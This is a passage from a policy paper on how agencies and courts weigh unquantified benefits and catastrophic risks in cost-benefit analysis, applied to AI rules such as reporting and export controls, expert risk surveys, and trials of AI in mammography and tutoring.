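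Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have financed their fighting partly by trading in gold, tin and other minerals. In 2010 Congress ordered the SEC to make companies investigate and disclose whether the minerals in their products came from the region. The SEC estimated that its rule would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million in each later year. It gave no figure for the benefits, which it described as less violence and more stability.

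The National Association of Manufacturers sued, arguing that the SEC had not determined whether the rule would work. The D.C. Circuit upheld the economic analysis, though it struck down part of the required disclosure on free-speech grounds. Judge Randolph (2014), in *National Association of Manufacturers v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, wrote that an agency does not have to "measure the immeasurable". The benefits would occur amid a distant war about which there was little reliable information, and the SEC had no expertise in the subject.

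The SEC had been thorough about the costs, which were easier to count. Schwartz and Nelson (2019) break the manufacturers' cost estimate into revising contracts with suppliers, upgrading computer systems, verifying information and paying for audits. Randolph thought estimating the lives saved would be pointless, because comparing lives with dollars would be "an apples-to-bricks comparison".

That goes too far, since agencies regularly compare lives with dollars. At $9.1 million per statistical life, the figure TSA used for its scanners, preventing about 23 to 67 deaths a year would cover the yearly costs. Covering the initial cost would require preventing another 330 to 440 in total. A value based on American wages may not suit deaths in the Congo, and the calculation leaves out rapes and displacement. But readers could have compared these numbers with the death toll of a war that had killed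 millions.

The SEC's strongest defense was that Congress had already concluded that disclosure would help, and that the SEC could not find otherwise without defying an order to write the rule. The SEC also cited Congress's goal when it decided details that Congress had left open, such as whether to exempt companies that used only tiny amounts.

An agency without such an order has less freedom to rely on benefits it has not quantified. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos. The EPA had counted the lives saved over 13 years and treated any saved later as an unquantified benefit. The court accepted that unquantified benefits can decide a close case, but held that they cannot make up for a very large gap between costs and priced benefits. The law behind the ban required the EPA to weigh costs, and the EPA could have extended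 its calculation beyond 13 years.

These decisions come from different courts and statutes, but they suggest a working standard:

| What the agency has | What it should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published values or usable data from commenters | Use them or explain why not | Truck standards, share buybacks |
| Evidence about a cost that it expects | Give an estimate or a range | Shareholder candidates |
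| No reliable data, and an order from Congress to act | Describe the benefit and explain why there is no number | Congo minerals |
| A claim from critics with no evidence behind it | Usually little or nothing | A waste incinerator in Spokane |

In its defense, NHTSA cited a 1992 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the EPA's choice to allow an incinerator without considering recycling as a way to reduce its pollution. The court ruled that way because the challengers had no hard evidence that recycling would help once the incinerator had modern pollution controls. In the truck case, the court distinguished that decision because NHTSA's critics had supplied substantial evidence of what reducing carbon was worth.

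### Speculative costs and speculative benefits

Courts apply the same test to claims about costs and claims about benefits. Ginsburg was equally firm in rejecting the SEC's guess that companies would spend little and its prediction that boards would improve. In the truck case, the agency lost even though the effect it left out was a benefit of stricter regulation.

In practice the test is harder on whoever defends the agency's decision. Commenters warned that union and government pension funds might threaten to nominate directors to win concessions for workers, and they did not have to show how often this would happen. Ginsburg found good reason to think such funds would use the rule, and faulted the SEC for not responding adequately. An agency that claimed an equally uncertain benefit would have to support it.

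If critics of an AI safeguard, such as a testing requirement, submitted credible evidence that it would delay a particular treatment, the agency would have to respond, even if it doubted the estimate. The agency would not have the same duty to respond to an unsupported prediction that the requirement would deprive society of future cures. If an agency repealed the safeguard to gain those cures, it would have to support the prediction itself.

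The SEC had argued that investors might worry about improper buybacks as long as these were possible. Smith answered that concern about uncertainty should increase with both the probability and the size of the problem, so the SEC had to show that improper buybacks were a genuine problem. This is close to expected-value reasoning, but it gives little guidance on very unlikely but enormously harmful events.

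The evidence courts require also depends on the legal claim. In the same opinion, Smith rejected a First Amendment challenge to the buyback rule because the SEC had shown that the harm to investors was more than purely hypothetical. The same showing did not satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies more discretion to omit distant effects, at least in environmental reviews. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. A federal board had approved the railway without fully studying the extra drilling and refining that might follow. The justices upheld the review because the drilling and refining would be separate projects, and they told lower courts to defer to agencies on how far to trace such effects.

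This decision interprets a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects, not to weigh costs against benefits. An agency might still cite it to justify ignoring discoveries that a delayed AI model could have led to, or misuse that could follow a repeal.

### Repeals

*State Farm* was itself about a repeal. In 1981 NHTSA withdrew a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts before it took effect. Because carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could detach, NHTSA said it was no longer confident that the requirement would save many lives. The Supreme Court held that a repeal gets the same kind of review as a new rule, and that an agency cannot justify a repeal merely by saying that the rule's benefits are uncertain. NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags alone, which would have avoided the problem with the belts.

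This precedent makes the EPA's decision to stop putting a dollar value on deaths from fine particles harder to defend. An agency may change its methods, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons. The EPA did announce the change and still reported emissions in tons, so it has a better defense than NHTSA, which neither quantified nor discussed carbon in its analysis.

The greenhouse-gas repeal is different because it depends mainly on the EPA's view of its legal powers. If the courts reject that view, they can uphold the repeal only on another ground the EPA relied on, and any economic ground would be open to the objections that defeated NHTSA.

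Public comments were essential to the challengers in both the truck and buyback cases because they showed that each agency had usable figures before it decided. OIRA's 2025 memorandum encourages agencies to repeal plainly unlawful rules without asking for comments. Challengers could then object that the agency took no comments, but they would find it harder to prove that it had ignored good data.

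### Whether judges favor what is easy to count

Critics of the shareholder decision think the court demanded too much. In *Cost Benefit Analysis and Business Roundtable*, Brown (2012) calls the decision more a policy statement than a legal opinion. Brown points out that the SEC had published 80 pages of cost-benefit analysis and that the opinion never mentions deference. Mongone questions how much analysis Congress wanted when it told the SEC in 1996 to consider economic effects, since the answer determines how closely judges should examine the agency's analysis.

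Critics argue more broadly that this kind of review favors effects that are easy to count. Nobody can document a disaster that a rule prevented in the way companies can document what the rule costs them. An agency that expects a lawsuit may therefore weaken a rule whose benefits are hard to measure, or never propose it.

Defenders of strict review mainly reply that courts ask for an explanation, not necessarily a number. The SEC won the minerals case with no figure for benefits, and Smith explicitly allowed the agency to rely on qualitative analysis. The truck decision favored a benefit many people considered too hard to price. Defenders add that agencies often write their economic analyses to support decisions they have already made, and would have little reason to improve them if judges did not review them.

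The reply states the law correctly but does not fully answer the criticism. The minerals rule survived largely because Congress had ordered it. An agency that uses a general power to address a new danger cannot rely on such an order, and new dangers also have the least data. An AI safeguard could easily be in this position.

Strict review can also discourage agencies from attempting an analysis. In *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Kraus and Raso suggest that the SEC took on a "suicide mission" when it volunteered decades ago to do cost-benefit analysis. NHTSA had said it based its standard on net benefits, and the SEC had claimed to quantify the effects of its buyback rule wherever possible. In both cases the judges held the agency to what it said it had done. An agency could reduce that risk by promising less, but it would still have to explain its decision and meet any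 duty in its statute to weigh costs.

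## Published cost-benefit analyses of AI rules and catastrophic risk

Federal agencies have published little economic analysis of their measures on advanced AI. The most detailed figures on AI catastrophe come from researchers outside government, who usually estimate the size of the danger rather than how much a particular rule would reduce it.

### The 2024 reporting proposal

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposed rule the following September in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter if they were training, or planned to train within six months, a model that took more than 10^26 calculations. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had the same duty. Companies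 would then have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions about security and about tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons.

The Bureau estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year. The Bureau did not convert the hours into dollars, but at an assumed $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million a year. It classed the proposal as significant, but paperwork alone could not have made it economically significant, because each hour would have had to cost $40,000 to reach the $200 million threshold that applied at the time.

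The Bureau described the benefits only in words. It said the reports would help the government find out which models the defense industry could rely on, whether hackers could steal or disable them, and what adversaries might do with them. The Bureau did not estimate how often a report would reveal a problem or what officials would do about it, though the benefit depends on both.

The Bureau did not discuss lost innovation as a cost. It presented the reports partly as a way to help the industry, since they might show that the government should stimulate the development of certain models. It was reasonable to ignore research delays from the paperwork itself, because a few hundred hours would hardly slow a company that can afford this much computing. But the reports could have led to restrictions that slowed companies down, and a leak could have exposed their secrets. The Bureau called the information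 extremely sensitive and asked for advice on storing it, but did not list a leak among the costs.

The Bureau could easily have done a break-even calculation. If the reports cost $1 million a year and a disaster would cost $100 billion, the reports would break even if they lowered the yearly probability of the disaster by one in 100,000. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any form that a company could fill out in a few hundred hours, because such a small reduction sounds achievable. The Bureau could have made a better case by describing one plausible sequence of events, such as a test result that led officials to protect a particular computer network before the model's release.

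CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, called quarterly reports too burdensome and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. Fewer reports would save hours, but an annual report might reach the government after a company had trained and released a model. An agency could compare the schedules by estimating how many hours each one saves and how much older the information would be. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Department had issued a final rule.

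### The 2025 export rule

In the last week of the Biden administration, the same Bureau issued a much more ambitious rule. It required licenses to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, and to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who has them can use to run it). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) discusses AI's risks and benefits in its opening pages without quantifying either. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The benefits include better access to healthcare, education and food, provided that approved organizations use the models under secure conditions.

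The Bureau therefore acknowledged the kind of benefit that its rule might delay. If a hospital network abroad could not get chips for a diagnostic system, an analyst would count the loss to its patients as a forgone benefit. Under the 2003 circular, agencies focus on effects inside the United States and report effects abroad separately, so the main totals would not include this loss.

The Bureau delayed most compliance until May 15, 2025, because the rule imposed new requirements on a fast-moving industry that the Bureau considered central to innovation. The delay gave companies four months to study the rule and comment on it.

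The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lists the rule as significant, but the rule's public docket contained no supporting documents in May 2025, when it had received 67 comments. Agencies often post a separate impact analysis in the docket. The Bureau has analyzed the costs and benefits of other rules, including, according to GAO, its rule on foreign technology in internet-connected vehicles.

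Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that limits on chip sales would create scarcity and raise prices, helping the large companies with the broadest approval and hurting everyone else. Economists could estimate some of this from earlier chip shortages. They would have to separate the extra money buyers pay sellers, which is a transfer, from the loss to society, which comes from computing that nobody gets to use.

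The article also predicted that countries such as Brazil, India and Israel would build supply chains that avoided American technology. If they did, American companies would lose sales and the controls would provide less protection. An agency would then have to raise its cost estimate and lower its benefit estimate.

### Measures without public comment

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the export rule, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce it. Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said its decision would keep the United States ahead in AI innovation. It did not estimate how much innovation the rule would have prevented or how much security the country would lose without it.

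In its May 2026 decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO found that the export rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not completed a formal repeal. It also found that the press release was a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the Bureau sent OIRA a final replacement rule on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13. The Bureau had earlier said it planned to rescind parts of the Biden rule and issue a more streamlined one. Commerce has suspended the Biden rule in practice but has not completed the formal repeal that would require it to count the lost benefits.

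Courts also put far less pressure on export regulators than on other agencies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the Administrative Procedure Act's public comment requirement and judicial review provisions. Chipmakers therefore could not have challenged this rule as business groups challenged the SEC's buyback rule, by showing that the agency had ignored usable data. OIRA can still ask for an analysis, since Clinton's order covers rules on nonmilitary exports, but the public does not see OIRA's exchange with the agency until it is over.

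Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon might be dangerous, and advance notice of an export ban gives buyers time to stockpile. An agency can still publish its estimate of lost sales and a wide range for the risk it expects to remove.

The voluntary framework of June 2026, which gives the government early access to powerful models, has even less of a public record. Clinton's order requires an analysis of regulations, so it doesn't cover a voluntary arrangement, and the administration appears to have published no cost-benefit analysis of the framework. Early access could still delay a release if companies feel unable to refuse. Without a published analysis, the public can't tell how long any delays are or what the tests have found.

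### California's duty to consider innovation

California law requires an agency that proposes a major regulation to assess the regulation's effect on jobs, investment and "incentives for innovation". In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency published an assessment of a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decisions, such as the use of software to screen job applicants. The agency estimated that businesses would spend about $3.5 billion in the first year, and that the benefits would be $1.5 billion in the first year and $66.3 billion in 2036.

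These totals are of little use for judging AI rules, because the monetized benefits came from preventing cybercrime. The agency described harms such as an applicant's loss when a faulty program rejects them, but did not put a dollar value on them. A reader of the totals alone might conclude that the rules on automated decisions were an excellent investment, when most of the measured return came from the audits. An agency that combines several measures should show the costs and benefits of each, since it could adopt some and drop others.

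The International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favors light regulation, wants federal agencies to add formal innovation assessments to their analyses of AI rules. The assessments would quantify the effects on new companies, competition and the country's technological competitiveness. Agencies can count new companies, but competitiveness has no agreed unit. Agencies also risk double counting. If a rule keeps a company out of the market and customers pay higher prices as a result, adding the company's lost sales to the customers' losses counts part of the harm twice.

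### Standard methods applied to human extinction

None of these official documents puts a value on preventing a catastrophe. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley tried to do so in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), using the methods that US agencies apply to ordinary safety rules. They conclude that the United States should spend much more on prevention for the sake of people alive today, and that the case for prevention does not depend on longtermism, the view that effects on people in the far future should dominate our decisions.

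Shulman and Thornley draw on published estimates of the danger, including those of the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at one in six. He attributed a one-in-ten chance to AI and a one-in-thirty chance to engineered pandemics. Shulman and Thornley judge that a set of measures against several such threats would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

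In a population of about 330 million Americans, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk saves 330,000 lives in expectation. At a cost of $400 billion, that is about $1.2 million per life, far below the roughly $10 million that agencies are willing to spend. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefits are about eight times the cost, even without counting people in other countries or future generations.

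The calculation values only a change in the risk of death, not the certain death of a whole population. Over ten years, each American's risk falls by one in a thousand, which is worth $10,000 at the usual rate, and each pays about $1,200. The risk reduction is larger than those in most wage studies, but people make choices about risks of this size.

The weak point is Shulman and Thornley's estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is an untested judgment about a collection of measures. The measures would break even at a reduction of about 0.012 points, so the conclusion holds if the estimate is five times too high but fails if it is ten times too high. Their cost figure also covers government spending, but a rule that delayed AI would forgo benefits as well, which could be larger than the spending. The paper makes a good case that an ordinary cost-benefit test can support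 large spending on reducing catastrophic risk, but it can't show that any particular AI safeguard passes that test.

### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide more recent probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing other people's. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

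The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years, and could spread the points widely if they were unsure.

They did this twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments continue what they already do. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they also make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average probabilities of a catastrophe by 2030 were highest for these risks:

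| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, the probability stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

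An economist would find the definition of a catastrophe difficult to use because its thresholds differ so much in value. A harm qualified if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. At $10 million per statistical life, a million deaths is a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A 12% chance of a catastrophe could therefore mean an expected loss of $12 billion or more than $1 trillion, depending on which kind the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to picture.

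The probabilities also can't be added, because the same event, such as a cyberattack by an AI system with dangerous capabilities, might count under several headings. With mitigations, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 12% if all the risks led to the same events. If the risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, it would be 71%. The study did not ask experts for the combined probability.

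There are also reasons to think the figures are too high. People who choose to work on AI risk, and who volunteer for a survey about it, are probably more worried than other AI specialists. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though for a much larger disaster that killed 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is reassuring about the general scale, but a safeguard that breaks even when the risk is 10% would have costs far above its benefits if the risk were 1%.

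The survey is good evidence of what these specialists believe and which risks they consider most serious. It also supports one part of the case for regulation. The experts judged that users and the public were most exposed to harm, while developers and governments were most responsible for preventing it. Economists expect people who could prevent a harm to do too little about it when it falls mostly on others.

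For dangerous capabilities, the experts' estimate of risk was almost 10 percentage points lower in the scenario with mitigations, a difference worth about $10 billion at the financial threshold. This difference should not be read as the benefit of regulation, because the experts received no list of mitigations. One might have imagined a licensing system and another some voluntary tests. The study did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The scenario also assumes that the efforts are cost-effective, so an agency could not cite the result as evidence that a measure is worth its cost.

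### Scenarios for underwriters

A survey can cover only the dangers that its designers have thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the central difficulty with advanced AI. When a drug company tests a new medicine, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, so analysts do not know which events to assign probabilities to.

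Their proposal has three steps. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Finally, decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures. The teams repeat the process regularly so that they consider more of the possible disasters.

Terrorism insurance is the precedent. In 2024 the US government asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions gave the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighborhoods downwind. Insurers had no experience of such an attack, but they knew which buildings and workers they covered in those neighborhoods.

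The example supports only half of the proposal, because the insurers had to estimate the damage from an assumed attack but not its probability. For AI, the probability is harder to estimate than the damage. An underwriter can estimate the cost of a week without electricity in Texas, but has no claims history to show how often an AI system will cause such an outage.

Carpenter and colleagues begin their mathematics with a standard insurance model. If *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, and *Z*<sub>i</sub> is the loss from catastrophe *i*, the total loss is:

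*X*(*t*) = *Z*<sub>1</sub> + *Z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *Z*<sub>N(t)</sub>

In the simplest version, catastrophes happen at a constant average rate and their size does not depend on how many there have been. The expected yearly loss is then the rate multiplied by the average loss. One catastrophe every 50 years with an average loss of $50 billion comes to $1 billion a year. A safeguard that prevented a fifth of them would be worth $200 million a year.

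They extend this model to compare their process with one that uses only past events, and find that theirs gives more complete and better-calibrated estimates under assumptions about its costs that they consider reasonable. The comparison favors any method that produces sensible guesses, because an analyst who relies on history alone will put the cost of an unprecedented disaster at zero. The result depends on underwriters being able to tell plausible scenarios from implausible ones, which a mathematical model can't test.

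Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable, but psychologists have found that it can make people think the scenario is more likely. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent of each other. This should help, because underwriters have less reason to defend a story somebody else wrote. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears, because underwriters can't price a vague warning until it becomes a specific sequence of events. An agency could test the method cheaply on smaller AI incidents, which happen often enough to check the estimates.

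### From total risk to the effect of a safeguard

Even a perfect estimate of the total risk from AI would not give an agency the benefit of a rule. It needs the difference between the risk with the rule and the risk without it. One way to estimate this is to multiply four factors:

Δ*p* = *p* × *s* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

Here *p* is the probability of a catastrophe without the rule, *s* is the share of that probability that comes from the route the rule addresses, *e* is the chance that the rule blocks this route, and *d* is the share of blocked attempts that succeed some other way, for example with a foreign model the rule does not cover.

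Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule requires developers to test whether their models can help make biological weapons. The chance of an AI catastrophe over five years is 10%, and such weapons account for 30% of that risk. The tests would block a fifth of the attempts, but a quarter of the blocked attempts would succeed with another model. The rule then lowers the risk by 0.45 percentage points. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the benefit is $450 million. An advocate who counted the whole 10% would claim $10 billion, and would conclude that the rule was worth adopting at a cost of $1 billion, which is more than twice its actual benefit.

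The conclusion changes again if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, since the benefit is then $45 billion. But if *e* is zero, the benefit is zero however large the loss, and research on the total danger won't show whether a particular test works.

Experiments can help with that. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. That result is out of date because the models of 2026 are far more capable, but the design is still useful. An agency could get some evidence about *e* by giving some teams a model with a safeguard, giving others the same model without it, and comparing their plans. The teams would also have to be free to switch to other models, or the experiment would miss *d*.

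## Applying the rules to AI benefits and catastrophic risk

An agency weighing an AI safeguard would start by sorting the claims on each side by how they are expressed. Circular A-4 ranks dollars first, then other numbers, then words. Randomized trials now provide good numbers for some benefits of AI. But they measure how much an AI tool helps people, and the agency needs to know how much of that benefit the safeguard would take away.

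### Benefits that researchers have measured

Some of the best evidence for AI's benefits comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this practice or a system that used AI to pick out the scans that needed a second reader and to highlight suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Using AI also cut their reading by 44.2%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

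The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Among a million women screened, that would be about 210 fewer of these cancers, but the statistical uncertainty ranges from about 620 fewer to 320 more.

If a safeguard kept this system out of clinics that screen a million women a year, a one-year delay would mean about 1,400 fewer cancers found at screening, based on the review's detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with the system and 5.0 without it. An agency could put a price on the radiologists' extra hours but not yet on the missed detections, because finding a cancer earlier does not always save a life and the trial did not measure deaths. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, published by Medical Dialogues, reports that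 Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, wants studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness.

The agency would also have to decide whether the Swedish results apply in the United States, where only one radiologist usually reads each scan. The review describes a Korean study of single readers in which AI raised detection by a smaller 13.8%. That study is probably the better guide for an American rule.

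A tool's benefits count as forgone only if the safeguard covers the tool. A program that reads mammograms is small and specialized, so a testing rule for the most powerful general models would almost certainly not cover it. The forgone benefit would then be zero, however good the trial was.

The results for AI tutors are more mixed. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone in which teachers used Google's AI model in half of their math lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already strong gained most, and the results imply a gain of only about 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below average. Google had an interest in the outcome, but it hired an outside organization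 to write and administer the tests.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who practiced on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year over students in ordinary remedial classes. Earlier research suggests that the same practice without the AI tutor would have produced about the same gain. Most students rarely used the tutor, and the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake.

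The Tennessee result shows why the baseline matters. If a safeguard removed Khanmigo but left the practice exercises in place, students might lose almost nothing. An analyst who counted the whole 0.06 to 0.08 as a forgone benefit would credit the AI with gains from ordinary software.

AI help can also do harm. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. An agency that treated every restriction on AI as a loss to users would have counted this one as a loss when it was a gain.

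Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023, amid predictions that AI tutors would transform education. Three years later, its leaders acknowledged that the tutor had been "a non-event" for most students. If an agency had used those predictions to estimate the cost of delaying Khanmigo by a year, its figure would have been far too high. The case supports Oreopoulos and Low's advice to base projections on how people actually use the technology. But Khanmigo is only one product, and Khan Academy has since redesigned it, so the case doesn't show that forecasts about AI are usually too optimistic.

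### Promises of cures and promises of safety

The claim that AI will cure many diseases may well be true, but an agency cannot estimate a safeguard's cost from it alone, because it includes no baseline, probability or causal link to the safeguard. The claim that a safeguard prevents a catastrophe often has the same gaps.

An agency can put the same questions to both sides:

| Subject | Claim that the safeguard delays cures | Claim that the safeguard prevents a catastrophe |
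|---|---|---|
| Baseline | When would patients get the treatment without the safeguard? | What tests would the developer do anyway? |
| Probability | How likely is the AI system to find a treatment that works? | How likely is the catastrophe without the safeguard? |
| Causal link | Does the safeguard cover this system, and for how long would it hold up the research? | How often would the tests find the danger, and what would the developer then have to do? |
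| Substitutes | Could the researchers use another model? | Could attackers use another model? |

A company might have good evidence for a claim about cures if its current model has already found two promising antibiotics. The company could show how much faster the next model works and how many months the safeguard would add to discovery. The agency would still have to ask about the other steps between discovery and treatment. If the antibiotics will wait a year for a place in a clinical trial anyway, discovering them three months later may not delay treatment.

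A comparable claim for the safeguard might be that, in two earlier models, outside testers found a dangerous ability that the developers' own tests had missed, and the developers fixed the problem before release. The agency could estimate how often this would happen again. It would still need to judge how likely someone was to use the ability to cause a disaster.

The answers about substitutes tend to be the same for scientists and attackers. If a good alternative model is freely available, both groups lose little when the safeguard delays one company's system. An advocate who says that researchers can easily switch to another model but terrorists can't has to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the other developers may screen their users.

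### A worked example

Suppose an AI safeguard costs $30 billion in compliance and well-supported forgone benefits. The catastrophe it might prevent would kill one million people. At $12 million per statistical life, close to the figure the FDA used in 2022, the loss is $12 trillion. All figures are illustrative and in present value.

The safeguard breaks even if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by $30 billion divided by $12 trillion, or 0.25 percentage points.

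Now suppose opponents say that the safeguard would also cost society $1 trillion in future discoveries. Multiplying this loss by the probability that the safeguard would cause it gives an expected cost, which the agency adds to the $30 billion:

| Probability of losing $1 trillion because of the safeguard | Expected extra cost | Total cost | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
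| 0% | $0 | $30 billion | 0.25 points |
| 1% | $10 billion | $40 billion | 0.33 points |
| 10% | $100 billion | $130 billion | 1.1 points |
| 50% | $500 billion | $530 billion | 4.4 points |

If the catastrophe has a 2% probability without the safeguard, the safeguard has to remove an eighth of the risk to break even in the first row, a sixth in the second, and more than half in the third. It can't break even in the last row, because it would have to remove more than the 2 percentage points of risk that exist.

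The claim about discoveries therefore makes little difference if its probability is 1% but decides the result if its probability is 50%. An opponent who gives only the size of the loss omits the probability, which matters most. The relevant probability is the chance that society would lose the discoveries *because of the safeguard*, which may be very small even if AI is almost certain to make them eventually.

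Supporters of the safeguard can change the result just as easily by raising the death toll. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people rather than one million, every figure in the last column falls to a tenth, and the safeguard in the last row would need to lower the risk by 0.44 points to break even. An agency should require the same kind of evidence for the extra nine million deaths as for the trillion dollars.

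### Delay and permanent loss

Most safeguards delay benefits rather than destroy them. Suppose AI would bring a one-time gain of $1 trillion, and the safeguard is certain to delay it by a year. At a 3% discount rate, $1 trillion a year from now is worth $971 billion today, so the delay costs about $29 billion. At 7% it costs about $65 billion. Adding the cost of delay to the $30 billion raises the break-even reduction from 0.25 points to 0.49 at the 3% rate, or 0.80 at 7%. If the safeguard were certain to eliminate the gain permanently, it would have to lower the risk by 8.6 points to break even.

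The same percentages apply to any stream of benefits that starts a year late and is otherwise unchanged. A treatment worth $30 billion a year forever has a present value of $1 trillion at a 3% discount rate. Delaying it by a year loses the first $30 billion, which is worth about $29 billion today.

The calculation counts the people who would die during the year's delay. If the treatment's whole value is in saving lives, $30 billion a year at $12 million per death avoided is 2,500 deaths avoided each year, so a year's delay means 2,500 more deaths. Lowering the probability of a million deaths by 0.25 percentage points saves the same number of lives on average. Some critics of slowing AI down say that talk of "delay" hides the fact that people who die during that year lose everything. The critics are right that these deaths belong in the analysis, but the total is far smaller than if nobody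 ever got the treatment.

Some delays turn into permanent losses. The only company with the right data might give up on the research, or a temporary restriction might become an indefinite ban. Anyone who claims the full $1 trillion should explain how the delay would become permanent and estimate the probability that it will.

Supporters of the safeguard have to make the same distinction. Suppose it removes one percentage point of risk, worth $120 billion if the reduction is permanent. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model a year later, the safeguard has only delayed the danger by a year. At the same discount rates, that delay is worth between $3.5 billion and $7.9 billion, well below the $30 billion cost. The delay would be worth more if people used the year to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines or fixing vulnerable computer systems. Supporters could then try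 to estimate how much the preparations would help.

### The case that AI's benefits outweigh the risk

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he argues that regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the danger is neither imminent nor probable. He also argues that national rules might help rogue countries overtake democracies, and that nobody could verify an international ban. He would rather subsidize the development of safe AI.

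*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes another part of the argument, in which McGinnis contrasts "the certainty of substantial benefits" with the lack of consensus that AI is an existential threat. AI's total benefits are substantial and certain, as the mammography trial helps to show, but a safeguard would remove only some of them, so only those belong in the comparison. A lack of consensus also doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If half of the experts put the probability at 2% and half put it at zero, there would be no consensus, but an agency that trusted both groups equally would use 1%.

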